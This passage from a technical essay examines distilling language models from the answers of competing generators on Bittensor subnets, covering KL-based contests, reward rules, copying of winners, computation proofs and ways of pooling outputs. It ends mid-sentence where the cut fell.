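# Distilling a model from the outputs of many competing generators in a decentralised network, and repeating the process to improve it

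## What it means to distil a market of models

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more other models, the teachers. Companies mostly use it to turn a large model they already own into a smaller and cheaper one. The teachers can also come from a market. On Bittensor, a decentralised network with its own cryptocurrency, independent operators compete for pay by answering the same tasks, and anyone who collects their answers can train a single student on them. The student can then join the network as a competitor, and its answers can be among those used to train the next student. The hope is that each student will be better than the last, but training on the outputs of related models can also make a student worse.

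### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces distillation to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two other Google researchers, who wanted to compress an ensemble of models into one. Researchers at the time often used ensembles, combining the predictions of several models to improve accuracy, but running every model in parallel was slow and expensive. A market of models can be seen as an ensemble whose members have different owners.

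Hinton and the other researchers trained the student on the probability the teacher gave each possible answer, not just on its final answer. An image classifier might give a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. The researchers called these probabilities soft targets. They contain information that the label "dog" lacks, namely that dogs look a lot like cats and hardly at all like cars, so a student trained on them needs fewer examples.

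A language model produces the same kind of output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. To distil from full probabilities, the trainer records the teacher's whole distribution at each position and adjusts the student until its own distribution comes close. The usual measure of the remaining gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For teacher probabilities $p_i$ and student probabilities $q_i$ over the same options, it is

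$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If a teacher gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a student gives each of them 0.5, the divergence is $0.7 \ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 \ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.2355 - 0.1532$, or about 0.082 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The measure isn't symmetric, and swapping teacher and student gives 0.087. The difference is tiny here, but when a small student can't match all of a large teacher's distribution, the direction of the measure affects which parts the student matches poorly.

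Often the teacher's probabilities are unavailable because its owner sells only the text. An outsider can still prompt the teacher and train on its answers, as Quanta Magazine points out, and much of what people now call distillation works this way. It is effective, but each answer carries less information than the full probabilities. In the two-word example, each answer contains only one of the words, so the 0.7 has to be estimated by counting answers. The standard error is about 0.14 with ten answers and about 0.014 with a thousand. An option as unlikely as the car above appears on average once in two hundred answers. With unlimited text, the student would learn the same thing as it would from the full probabilities, since both kinds of training have the same optimum, but real training sets have only one or a few answers per prompt.

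Training on text has advantages in a market of models. Any model can train on any other model's text, whereas comparing probabilities token by token normally requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. One can also check a finished answer and discard it if it is wrong, so choosing which answers to keep matters as much as choosing the teacher.

### Generators, validators and tokens

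Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate competition with its own task, scoring rule and participants. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants in each. Generators, which Bittensor calls miners, do the task, and validators score their work. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), a subnet's creator must specify the work itself, such as responding to a prompt, and the procedure by which validators query generators and turn the answers into numerical weights.

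Validators then post their weights to Bittensor's blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator controls. A formula called Yuma Consensus merges the weights. It accounts for how much of the network's currency, TAO, each validator holds, and it pushes validators towards agreement, according to *Finetuning Subnet*, documentation from Macrocosmos, a company that builds several subnets. Generators with high agreed scores receive newly minted TAO. Generators get 41% of what a subnet receives, validators get 41% and the subnet's owner gets 18%.

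Generators can earn enough to attract professionals. Kassab and Bloomberg (2025), in *Bittensor*, report that the network issued 7,200 TAO a day in January 2025, and a halving that Fortune (2025) covered in December 2025 brings this to 3,600. At the March 2026 price of about 345 dollars, that is roughly 1.2 million dollars a day across all subnets, of which about half a million would go to generators. Kassab and Bloomberg also write that hobbyists gave way to companies during 2024, and generalists to specialists in a single domain. This is plausible, although they are investors in the network (their firm, Crucible Labs, launched a validator) and their report is upbeat throughout.

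A validator that sends one prompt to many generators gets many answers to the same question, each with a score, which is already close to the form that a training set for distillation needs. But the scores measure whatever the subnet's creator chose to measure, and speed, agreement with a reference answer and resemblance to a famous model are all easier to score than usefulness as training data.

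### The proposal in the Bittensor white paper

The idea of distilling the network is older than the network itself, which *Incentivizing Intelligence* (Steeves, Shaabana and colleagues) dates to November 2021. The white paper *BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2020) already proposed distillation in its first version, published on 10 March 2020 under a different title. The paper was revised in March 2021. The later revision on Bittensor's website, *Bittensor* (Rao), explains the idea more fully under the heading "Knowledge Extraction".

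The market in that paper differs from today's subnets. It has no separate validators: every participant, or peer, runs a model of its own and ranks the others. A peer sends a batch of examples to other peers, receives their outputs, feeds a combination of those outputs into its local model, and compares the result with the correct labels. The error then shows how much each neighbour's output helped. Querying everybody would swamp the network's bandwidth, so each peer also trains a gate, a small component that chooses which neighbours to query for a given input and how much weight to put on each. With $f_j(x)$ for the output of peer $j$ on input $x$, and $g_j(x)$ for the gate's weight on that peer, the combined output is

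$$G(x) = \sum_j g_j(x)\, f_j(x).$$

Most of the weights are zero for any one input. The rest depend on the input, so a peer that is good at chemistry can count for a lot on a chemistry question and for nothing on a sonnet. (In the 2020 version $G(x)$ was a list of the peers' outputs and not yet a weighted sum.)

Distillation is a further step. A student model receives the same input $x$, predicts a distribution, and minimises its KL divergence from $G(x)$. Suppose the gate weights two peers equally, and one gives a pair of words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.7 and 0.3, the same as the teacher in the earlier example, and a student that starts at 0.5 and 0.5 has an initial KL divergence of 0.082 nats. Rao's gate instead combines logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Averaging logits gives a slightly different result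 here, 0.75 and 0.25, because the more confident peer counts for more.

Rao wanted a student for practical reasons. If every peer's model takes other peers' outputs as its input, no model can run unless the rest of the network is online, and nobody can put such a model into a product. The dependence is also recursive, since one peer's answer requires a second peer's, which requires a third's, and the chain may lead back to the first. A student that imitates $G(x)$ stops this recursion. A peer queries only its immediate neighbours, and each neighbour uses its own student in place of the peers further out. When a peer drops off the network, the others can use the student in its place. An owner of private data can test that data against the student without sending it to strangers. Eventually a participant could disconnect and run the student offline.

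Rao's section therefore presents the student as a substitute for the network and does not argue that the student would improve on it. A student that reached zero divergence would behave exactly like the gate's combination, errors included. Any gain over the individual peers must already be present in $G(x)$, which happens only if the peers make different mistakes and the gate weights them well. Averaging also discards information about how the peers differed. If the target is 0.7, the student cannot tell whether both peers gave 0.7 or one was nearly sure and the other was guessing, though a trainer might want to treat the two cases differently. The white paper reports no experiment on any of this.

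In the proposal, the gate also helps decide how much each peer is paid. Ideally, a peer's reward would equal how much removing it would reduce everyone else's accuracy. Calculating this exactly takes a lot of computation, so Rao suggests using the gate's weights as a stand-in. These are the same weights that determine how much the peer contributes to the student's target. Peers could ignore the formula and vote for their friends, because the ledger cannot inspect anyone's model, and most of the white paper is about making such collusion unprofitable.

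The early network's value as a teacher is doubtful. *Incentivizing Intelligence* describes 4,096 peers that could return logits, embeddings (numerical representations of a text) or plain text, so distillation from full probabilities was at least technically possible. But Steeves and colleagues put the combined size of the peers' models at 500 billion parameters, an average of about 122 million each, which is roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019. GPT-2 is also on their list of models that peers had downloaded ready-made, so many of the peers were probably running the same few models, and averaging the outputs of identical models gives the same result as using one of them.

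### Subnets 18 and 6 in 2024

In October 2023 an upgrade split Bittensor's single text market into subnets, and within a few months two of them formed something close to a distillation pipeline. Subnet 18, Cortex.t, produced synthetic text. Subnet 6, which the open-source AI group Nous Research set up in January 2024, paid for models fine-tuned on that text, meaning existing models trained further on a narrower body of data. Taostats' *Subnet 6 (zeta): Nous Finetuning* (2024) describes a continuous stream with new data every day, and calls this the first time one Bittensor subnet used another's data.

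In its announcement, Nous complained that developers could exploit public test sets and post high scores with mediocre models, according to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher (2024). The subnet would look for the open model that came closest to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It would use text that did not exist the day before, which is much harder to train on in advance.

GPT-4 was the natural yardstick because it had written the data. ChainCatcher names it as the only source at launch, and by April Shaughnessy (2024), in *Nous Research*, mentions both GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The code documentation, *Cortex.t Subnet*, says operators need paid access keys to OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3. It adds that their costs will come from those companies' charges rather than from computing, of which the subnet needs very little. The generators on subnet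 18 were therefore independent businesses reselling the output of three laboratories' models, and adding a hundred more would have added text without adding a new teacher. *Synthia*, a similar market on another token network, Commune, also used Claude 3 to produce explanations of varied subjects. It admitted any model in principle, but its validators aimed at Claude 3's level of quality.

The documentation for Cortex.t names distillation as an aim, with small models "mirroring the performance of their larger predecessors". It also mentions recycling model outputs into the system, but the subnet recycled prompts instead. It rewrote and extended old material to get new questions, following a method that Microsoft had used for a model called WizardLM. The documented design has no way for a winning model from subnet 6 to return to subnet 18 as a generator.

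The scoring is easiest to follow in subnet 37, the successor to subnet 6, which began with the same stream of synthetic text from subnet 18. Competitors published their models openly on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Validators downloaded them and compared their loss on random batches of the text. Loss is low when a model assigns high probability to the words that actually come next. According to Macrocosmos, only the top model in each competition earned anything. This amounts to ranking models by KL divergence, because a model's expected loss on a teacher's text equals the teacher's unpredictability, which is the same for every competitor, plus the KL divergence between teacher and model. If several teachers write the text, the target is their mixture, weighted by how much each has written. Pooling the text therefore combines the teachers roughly as Rao's gate does, except that the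 weights depend on how much text each teacher happened to supply and not on the question.

In *Subnet 37*, Macrocosmos promised rules against models built to resist further training, so that every competitor could start from the current leader. It also looked forward to a feedback loop in which Bittensor's subnets would collect, refine and train on data without outside help. The loop had little time to run, because new projects took over the subnets' numbered slots. By September 2024, TAO Times' *Subnets Expand to 52* lists subnet 6 as Infinite Games, a forecasting contest. Kassab and Bloomberg's survey of January 2025 still lists Cortex.t in slot 18, but the code for its replacement, the weather-forecasting project Zeus, appeared that month (Ørpheus AI, *SN18*, 2025). Zeus still held the slot in spring 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Zeus (SN18) Publishes Proof of Concept for Decentralized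 Weather Forecasting*. Macrocosmos noted in its newsletter that slot 37 had gone to Aurelius, an alignment project, by autumn 2025.

### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

People describe several quite different things as distilling a decentralised network, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

Rao proposed an arrangement in which many generators teach one student. The generators run different models, someone combines or filters their answers, and the student trains on what remains. The student may then draw on knowledge that no single generator contains in full. How well the answers are combined matters most in this arrangement, because a bad rule can lose what the best generator contributed. The networks ORO and Fortytwo have both trained models on their own outputs, and Fortytwo's model is for the Rust programming language.

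A distillation contest reverses this arrangement, with many competitors each training a student to imitate one fixed teacher. In Subnet 97, for example, Arbos specifies a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family as the only teacher. The competitors compete on training method, and they may well find better methods than one team would. But they all draw on the same source of knowledge, so their success is evidence about compression. Subnet 6 was nearly a contest of this kind, because the data that passed through its market came from GPT-4 and a couple of rival models.

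The third case is a network of many machines that all run one chosen model. Nineteen, a Bittensor subnet, pays operators for serving popular open models quickly and accurately, and Kassab and Bloomberg report that it reached 300 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Prime Intellect's data runs, which spread the generation of training text over many contributors' hardware, are another example. Such a network can produce a lot of text cheaply. But apart from random variation between samples, the text is what the chosen model would have produced in a single data centre. A many-teacher market needs original answers, whereas an operator in this kind of network whose answers stand out has probably broken something or cheated.

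The number of generators in a subnet does not show how many teacher models it has. A subnet with 256 generators could have 256 teachers, or only one if they all run the same model, so counting the teachers requires identifying the model that produced each answer.

### The four steps of a cycle

One full pass, from the market's answers to a student that competes in the market, is a cycle. It has four steps:

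1. **Generating.** Validators or customers send tasks to the network, and many generators answer each one. The record may contain only the final answer, the full trajectory (the reasoning and any calls to outside tools along the way), or, rarely, the probabilities.
2. **Selecting.** Someone pools, votes on, ranks or filters the answers. What survives is the aggregate output, and it becomes the training set.
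3. **Training.** The student learns to reproduce the aggregate output, either by matching probabilities or by fitting the text.
4. **Returning.** The student enters the network as a generator, and validators score it against the others on new tasks.

The 2024 subnets carried out the first three steps in some form. Returning the student to the market would have made them a cycle. A returned student changes the market that the next student learns from. If the operator keeps the student private, it is one of as many as 256 generators. If the operator publishes it, as subnet 37 required of its competitors, every other generator can download it and run it under its own name, so very few models may produce the next round of answers, even if those answers come from many accounts.

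## Paying generators for outputs worth training on

Operators produce whatever outputs earn the most at the lowest cost. If validators reward speed, operators run small models and give short answers, and if validators reward resemblance to GPT-4, they buy their answers from OpenAI. The reward rule therefore largely determines what kinds of answers are available before anyone filters them. For distillation, the answers should be good and the generators should differ from each other, but few reward rules pay operators to run a generator that differs from the rest.

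Some subnets pay for answers and others for whole models, which validators download and test. The incentives are much the same, except that rivals can copy a published model outright.

### One winner or many

Paying only the best generator gives every generator a strong reason to aim for first place, but it leaves nearly all of them unpaid. In late 2024, subnet 9 ran contests in pretraining language models and gave almost all the pay to the winners. In *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024), Crucible Labs counted six generators there and pointed to the high upfront cost and uncertain reward. The contest did well by its own measure, reaching what Crucible Labs calls state-of-the-art perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) on one dataset. But six competitors can supply at most six distinct teachers, and fewer if some of them run similar models.

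Paying generators according to the quality of their outputs supports more operators than paying only the best one. In the subnet that *Gradients* (2025) describes, each job of fine-tuning a language model goes to 10 to 20 generators. Each chooses its own learning rate, batch size and other settings, and earns in proportion to how well its model does on held-out data. Because a second-best result still earns money, an operator can afford to try an unusual approach.

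Graded pay rewards operators for registering duplicate accounts. Suppose ten equally good generators split the pay evenly, at 10% each. If one operator registers two more accounts running the same model, there are twelve accounts, and that operator collects 3/12, or 25%, of the pay without adding any new answers.

Affine, the project behind subnet 120, calls its winner-take-all contest "sybil-proof", meaning that extra identities gain nothing. This is right for exact copies, since only one can win, but extra accounts still help when the scoring is noisy. Suppose a challenger must beat the leader by two standard errors. A model exactly as good as the leader will do this by luck about 2.3% of the time. An operator who enters thirty slightly different versions, each tested on fresh questions, then has a 50% chance of taking all the pay without improving on the leader. If the required margin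 is three standard errors, the chance falls to 4%. Each attempt also costs a registration fee, which the operator has to weigh against a small chance at a large prize.

Rao's ideal in the white paper is to pay each generator according to how much worse the market would be without it. This would remove the gain from duplicates, because the market would be no worse without one of two identical generators. But it would also pay nothing to two honest operators who happened to pick the same model.

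Graded pay also requires measurements precise enough to tell the grades apart. On subnet 103, competitors submit combinations of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. *Capcomp pays for terseness, not capability* (2026), an anonymous audit, recomputed the subnet's grades from its published scores. The number of tokens in the output accounted for 56% of the differences between competitors' payouts. First place took 90% of the day's pay, even though the gap between the first and tenth place scores was less than one standard error. An anonymous audit is weak evidence, though anyone can repeat the calculation. If it is right, a student model trained on the winners' outputs would mostly learn to be brief.

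### Subnet 97 in March 2026

Distil, which Arbos runs as subnet 97, began as a simple contest. Under its March 2026 rules, competitors made smaller imitations of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with at most 5.25 billion parameters, or 15% of the teacher's 35 billion. They published their models on Hugging Face and recorded each one's address on the blockchain. Each account could only ever enter one model.

About every ten minutes, validators checked new entries for size, tokeniser and signs of copying. The current leader, called the king, received all of the pay. Validators tested the king and the valid challengers on the same 40 prompts from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The blockchain's block number determined the prompts, so nobody could know them beforehand. According to Distil's *How It Works*, the teacher continued each prompt by up to 512 tokens. The validator then computed the KL divergence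 between the teacher's and the student's predictions over the whole vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens.

A challenger replaced the king only if its score was more than 1% lower, so a king at 0.097 nats would lose only to a score below about 0.096. The margin was meant to prevent replacements caused by noise. Using the same prompts for both models also helps, since some texts are harder to predict than others. But 1% of 0.097 is only about 0.001 nats, so the margin works only if 40 prompts are enough to measure the difference between two models more precisely than that.

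Competition brought the scores down. An unmodified Qwen3.5-4B, which anyone could download and enter, scored roughly 0.10 to 0.15. At one point in March the king scored 0.0688, about a third to a half lower.

Arbos checked for copied models in two ways. It compared cryptographic hashes of the weights, which finds identical files but misses a copy with even one weight changed. It also compared the pattern of KL scores along the first two prompts and flagged any pair of models with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. When two models matched, Arbos disqualified the later entry and let the earlier one keep its claim.

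Neither check stopped a competitor from downloading the king, training it a little further and entering the result. Presumably Arbos wanted this, because publishing the winner helps everyone else improve faster. But it also gives competitors less reason to make a large effort. Getting from 0.097 to 0.0688 takes about 34 successive improvements of 1%. Someone who found a method worth all 34 would earn the same daily pay as someone who found one, and would give every rival a better starting point. A large lead lasts longer only if rivals find the published model hard to improve by another 1%. A leader who already has a better model might reasonably withhold it until someone else becomes king.

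If winners could keep their models secret, they would hold their advantage longer and could justify spending more to get it. Rivals would have to find their own methods, which is slower and wastes work. But the market would end up with more varied models, because publishing the winning models tends to produce many similar ones.

### What a low KL score was worth

A low KL score did not guarantee a usable model. On 17 April 2026 Arbos found an entry that answered "Hi" with loops of 4,096 tokens. The entry did worse than the unmodified 4-billion-parameter base model on every reasoning test, according to Distil's documentation as of June. Arbos explains that a student could win on KL by imitating the teacher's filler ("wait, let me reconsider") without reaching an answer.

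This could happen because the contest scored the student only on text that the teacher had written. At every position, the student was given a sensible passage and had to predict the next token. In use, a model has to continue its own text, and a small early error can lead it into passages unlike any it was scored on, so a student that predicts the teacher's text well may still be unable to finish a sentence of its own.

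Arbos added tests of mathematics, coding and other skills, but at first it used the same questions every round. Competitors overfitted to these questions, so their contest scores rose while their scores on held-out benchmarks such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short coding problems) stayed flat. ORO, whose subnet ran a contest for shopping agents, had the same problem with public tasks and switched to hidden ones, as Schilbe recounts in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*.

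From 9 May, Distil generated many of its questions afresh each round from the blockchain. Some come in pairs that differ only in people's names, and a model that has memorised the usual wording will fail one of the pair. Others contain irrelevant clauses to mislead a model that reacts to keywords. These tests are harder to memorise but not fully secret, because competitors can still study the program that writes the questions. Fresh questions vary in difficulty, so the king is now retested every round.

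The rules in June differed from March's in nearly every respect. The teacher since 2 May has been Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, and students may have up to 33 billion. More than 25 separate scores feed into the ranking. They cover the generated questions, closeness to the teacher (including on text the student wrote itself), ratings by a judge, and penalties for rambling. The original KL score has a weight of 0.05 out of a listed total of about 2. The final score is

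$$\text{final} = 0.75 \times \text{mean of the three lowest scores} + 0.25 \times \text{weighted mean of all scores}.$$

Suppose there are 25 equally weighted scores. A specialist gets 0.95 on 22 of them and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the other three, so its final score is 0.44. A generalist with 0.6 on everything gets 0.6 and wins. The formula makes sense for choosing a single model that people will use for everything, but it is a bad rule for collecting teachers, since somebody combining many models could use the specialist where it is strong and ignore it elsewhere.

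One change made the KL score easier to do well on. The teacher now returns probabilities for only its 20 most likely tokens at each position, and the validator rescales the student's probabilities for those 20 to add up to one. The score therefore ignores any probability the student gives to other tokens. If a teacher gives two words 0.7 and 0.3, and a student gives them 0.35 and 0.15 and puts the remaining 0.5 on nonsense, the student scores a perfect zero after rescaling, although the true divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Other parts of the combined score would probably penalise such a model.

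The noise was also greater than the original 1% margin might suggest. Arbos estimates that, before changes in May, chance alone dethroned the king in about 27% of rounds. Raising the required margin from 3% to 5%, asking more questions and averaging the five lowest scores brought this below 6%. A few days later, Arbos went back to averaging three scores, which may have raised the rate again.

### Building on the winner in subnet 120

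Copying the winner was part of the design of Affine, subnet 120. An early version of its documentation describes competitors as "forced to copy, download and improve" the leading model. A challenger had to outperform all the others on every one of a set of tasks whose answers a program could check, such as coding puzzles.

By August 2026 the contest had moved to a different kind of score, which *Affine SN120 mining harness*, a competitor's toolkit, sets out in detail. Each test item, or turn, is one step of a longer task. A teacher model writes a thought and then an action, such as a command to run. The challenger writes its own thought for the same turn. The validator measures how much that thought helps the teacher predict the teacher's own action:

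$$\Lambda = \ln p(\text{teacher's action} \mid \text{challenger's thought}) - \ln p(\text{teacher's action} \mid \text{no thought}).$$

If the teacher gives its action a probability of 0.50 without a thought and 0.52 after reading the challenger's thought, the score is $\ln(0.52/0.50)$, or about 0.039. So this contest, too, came to reward closeness to a teacher. A thought can score well without solving anything if it makes the teacher's choice easier to guess.

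The winners are close relatives. The toolkit trains a LoRA adapter on top of the current king and changes 160 of the model's 1,026 blocks of weights. Another competitor, in *uni a2af2bcf*, trained 8.36 million parameters, or 0.024% of the total. A third competitor skipped most of the training and mixed existing models. The recipe for *sn120-ring-r34-3085* starts from another competitor's model and adds

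$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + 0.3\,(\theta_{\text{donor}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + 0.85\,(\theta_{\text{king}} - \theta_{\text{base}}),$$

where each $\theta$ is a full set of weights and the donor is the same base with an adapter applied. In other words, the entry goes 85% of the way from the base to the king and then takes a small step in another direction. Anyone who gathered answers from the leading accounts on this subnet would be sampling one family of models.

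By 8 August the subnet had accepted 4 of 271 entries. It publishes complete records of past duels, so competitors can test their models before paying to enter. The toolkit does this with a cheaper score that needs only the challenger's model and that predicted the margin of published duels with an $R^2$ of 0.90. Screening a model this way costs about 5 to 8 dollars, compared with 33 for a full rehearsal. On 79 past duels, it would have rejected 92% of the challengers and kept both winners, but two winners are too few to show that it would keep the next one.

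These private tests also give some idea of whether a leader is really better. By mid-August a challenger had to win by two standard errors or 0.002, whichever was larger. A difference of 0.002 is tiny, equivalent to raising a probability from 0.500 to 0.501. At the beginning of the month the threshold was three standard errors and 0.02, but the score was defined differently.

*uni a2af2bcf* reports that its challenger led the king by 0.00189 on 160 turns, with a standard error of 0.00149, and states that this does not prove a win. The challenger won only 40% of the turns. The best eight turns (5%) contributed 0.00288, more than the entire lead, so the challenger was behind on the other 152 taken together. A real duel has 1,300 turns, which would cut the standard error to about 0.0005. Even if the measured lead were exactly right, it would narrowly miss the bar of 0.002.

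The merged model did slightly better, with a lead of 0.00236 and a standard error of about 0.0007. At 3.3 standard errors, the lead suggests that the model is probably better than the king at this test. But it clears the bar by only half a standard error, so a repeat could easily fail. Nearly all of the lead came from turns that required a tool call or a boxed final answer. On turns that required a shell command, the lead was 0.0003. The validator also lets competitors choose their own sampling settings, and this entry's settings file restricts the model to its more probable tokens. Part of a competitor's lead on this subnet may therefore come from restricted sampling, which tends to make output less varied and so less useful as training data.

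Competitors often test several versions of a model and enter the best, which further exaggerates leads. The toolkit recommends testing several versions, citing an operator who won with a model saved after 300 training steps, while the versions from steps 1,000 and 1,500 did not win.

Training data follows the exam as well. In *affine-lab*, a competitor worked out the chance that a duel would include each turn. The subnet sorts its 189,158 turns into 7,419 groups and draws one turn from each of 1,300 groups, so a turn in a group of size $n$ has a chance of

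$$\frac{1300}{7419} \times \frac{1}{n} \approx \frac{0.175}{n}.$$

A turn alone in its group is a hundred times as likely to appear as a turn in a group of a hundred. The competitor repeated examples in the training set in proportion to their chance of appearing, and chose them partly by how few tokens they took to generate. This is sensible preparation for the contest, but it means that the subnet's sampling scheme, presumably chosen for balance, determines what the models learn most about.

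The subnet has tried to limit memorisation by enlarging its pool of turns, which grew from 9,871 to 18,384 on 8 August and has grown tenfold since. The toolkit warns competitors against training on the turns they use for screening, because this "makes the screen look great and the real duel disappointing".

Some evidence comes from outside the contest, though from an earlier stage with different scoring. TAO Daily's *Affine-I Just ‘Benched’ Qwen3-32B across Several Benchmarks* reports that Affine-I, the product of a week's competition, beat Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on six of eight benchmarks. The article is promotional and the differences are mostly small. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, 82.32% against 81.71% is a difference of one problem. On Terminal-Bench, 5.62% against 3.37% is five tasks against three. The article emphasises SWE-Rebench, a software test with regularly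 refreshed tasks, where Affine-I scored 5.26% and Qwen3-32B scored zero. But 5.26% is one task in nineteen, and TAO Daily doesn't give the number of tasks, so the difference could be a single task. The largest lead, 10.34% against 2.34% on a multilingual software test, is more encouraging. Overall, these results suggest a modest real gain from a low base.

### Whether Bittensor as a whole pays for performance

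Subnets 97 and 120 are two contests out of more than a hundred. Lui and Sun made the broadest measurement, analysing 6.66 million daily records from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. The records cover 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that existed at the time. Both researchers work at FLock.io, which has its own decentralised AI platform.

Stake, the TAO that holders lock up and that gives validators their voting power, was extremely concentrated. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of it. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority. Rewards were less concentrated, with about 24% going to the top 1% in the median subnet.

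Stake matters for training data because it determines whose scores count. Yuma Consensus caps each generator's scores at the highest level supported by validators with at least half the stake, so a few large holders who agree can decide what a subnet pays for. Validators can also save money by copying another's scores, so agreement among twenty of them may reflect only one evaluation. *BT Consensus based Weights* models this as a repeated game in which the copier repeats another validator's previous move. Copying produces consensus, but not necessarily fair scores for generators.

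Lui and Sun also found that performance hardly predicted pay. Within a subnet, the correlation between a generator's performance and its pay was about 0.10 to 0.30, so performance accounted for at most 9% of the variation in pay. The correlation between a generator's stake and its pay was 0.50 to 0.80. They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality.

This conclusion is less certain than the one about concentration. The measure of a generator's performance is "trust", a score the network computes from how far validators agree about that generator, which doesn't directly measure whether its answers were right. We would also expect a weak correlation under winner-take-all pay, even when the best generator wins. If a subnet ranks 256 generators correctly and pays only the best one, the correlation between rank and pay is $\sqrt{3/257}$, or 0.11.

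The link between a generator's stake and its pay is odd too, because in Lui and Sun's formula, pay depends on the stake of the validators who score the generator, not on the generator's own stake. Higher pay may instead lead to higher stake, if successful generators leave their earnings in their wallets, where they count as stake.

Lui and Sun tested several remedies on the historical data. Ignoring stake above the 88th percentile raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. Paying generators directly for trust raised the correlation between trust and pay by up to 0.36, as one would expect. This change helps only if trust reflects the quality of a generator's outputs.

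Their data stop on 12 February 2025, the day before a major protocol upgrade called Dynamic TAO. Before the upgrade, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new TAO among the subnets. The division has since depended on how much stake people place in each subnet. Lui and Sun expected the upgrade to affect concentration materially. The contests in subnets 97 and 120 described above all took place under the newer system, so the study's figures don't apply to them directly.

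### Paying for computation instead

A validator who receives only text cannot tell what produced it. A rule based on quality therefore also rewards operators who resell a commercial model's answers, as subnet 18's rule did, whether or not that model's terms allow it.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, instead told contributors to its data runs which models to run. For SYNTHETIC-1, which began in February 2025, contributors ran DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on tasks drawn from a set of about 1.4 million in mathematics, coding and science. They produced about two million reasoning traces. SYNTHETIC-2 produced about four million more that summer, using a newer version of R1 and other open models. Verifiers checked much of the output, using methods such as unit tests and comparison with known answers, and a judge scored answers to open-ended questions.

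The obvious way to cheat in such a run is to substitute a smaller model. Prime Intellect's researchers developed TOPLOC to detect this, and Ong and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper of the same name. A language model computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. The contributor records the largest activations every 32 tokens, compresses them into a short code and sends the code with the answer. A checker then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the specified model and compares the activations. The comparison allows small discrepancies because different graphics cards round numbers slightly differently.

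For Llama 3.1 8B, the TOPLOC code for 32 tokens takes 258 bytes, whereas storing all their final activations would take $32 \times 4096 \times 2$ bytes, or about 262 kilobytes. Checking is much faster than generating, because a model has to write tokens one after another but can process a finished text all at once. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision they tried, with no false alarms.

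A valid code is good evidence that the specified model processed the text, but it doesn't show that the model wrote it. A contributor could have a weaker model write the answer, then run the finished text through the specified model once to get the right activations. For its later training run INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect added checks on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, since text from a weaker model contains too many tokens to which the specified model assigns low probability. A contributor could also generate several answers with the specified model and submit the shortest. Fixing the random seeds in advance makes this harder. No proof of computation can show that an answer is correct, so the tests and judges are still necessary.

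The main advantage of this arrangement for distillation is that the trainer knows which model produced each answer. Duplicate accounts are also no longer a problem in themselves, since two accounts running the same model both do real work. But contributors have no reason to look for a better model than the one they are told to run. A competitive market also cannot easily use this method, because the checker needs a copy of the model's weights. It cannot verify an answer from a closed commercial model, or from a generator that keeps its model secret.

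## Combining and filtering the outputs of many generators

A question sent to a Bittensor subnet can return as many as 256 answers, which the trainer has to turn into training data for the student. The easiest approach is to train on all of them. The trainer can also average the generators' probabilities, take a vote, rank the answers, have another model merge them, or keep only those that pass a check. The task limits the choice, since a program can count votes on numerical answers and test code, but can't do either for essays or poems.

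### Pooling text and averaging probabilities

Pooling requires only the text. As with the synthetic text in subnet 37, the student learns an average of the generators, weighted by how much text each supplies. Suppose again that one generator gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a second gives them 0.5 each. If they supply equal amounts of text, the student learns 0.7 for the first word. If the second operator instead registers three identities, all running the same model, and supplies three quarters of the text, the student learns $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Neither model has changed, and no single answer looks wrong. Graded pay already gives operators a reason to register duplicate identities, so this shift can easily happen without anyone trying to influence the student.

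Averaging the probabilities directly lets the trainer choose the weights. A trainer who knows that three accounts run the same model can count them as one, which brings the result back to 0.7. But this requires every generator to reveal its probabilities and use the same tokenizer, and few markets meet both conditions.

Training on pooled text also has an advantage over averaging the generators' predictions with fixed weights. Suppose two generators contribute equal numbers of answers, and the first opens 90% of its answers with "Yes" and the second 50%. Of the pooled answers that open with "Yes", $0.9/1.4$, or 64%, came from the first generator, so after "Yes" the student gives more weight to that generator's predictions. A fixed average would still weight the two equally, even halfway through an argument that only one of them was likely to make.

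Both methods suit tasks with many acceptable answers, such as fiction or brainstorming, if the generators are all reasonably good. On questions with one right answer, they preserve the generators' mistakes. If 30% of the answers in the pool are right, a student that matches the pool will be right about 30% of the time. It may do better by always giving its most probable answer, but this amounts to taking a vote among the generators.

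### Voting when generators make the same mistakes

Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. The trainer keeps the most common answer to each question and some of the trajectories that led to it.

Take a yes-or-no question and five independent generators, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right with probability

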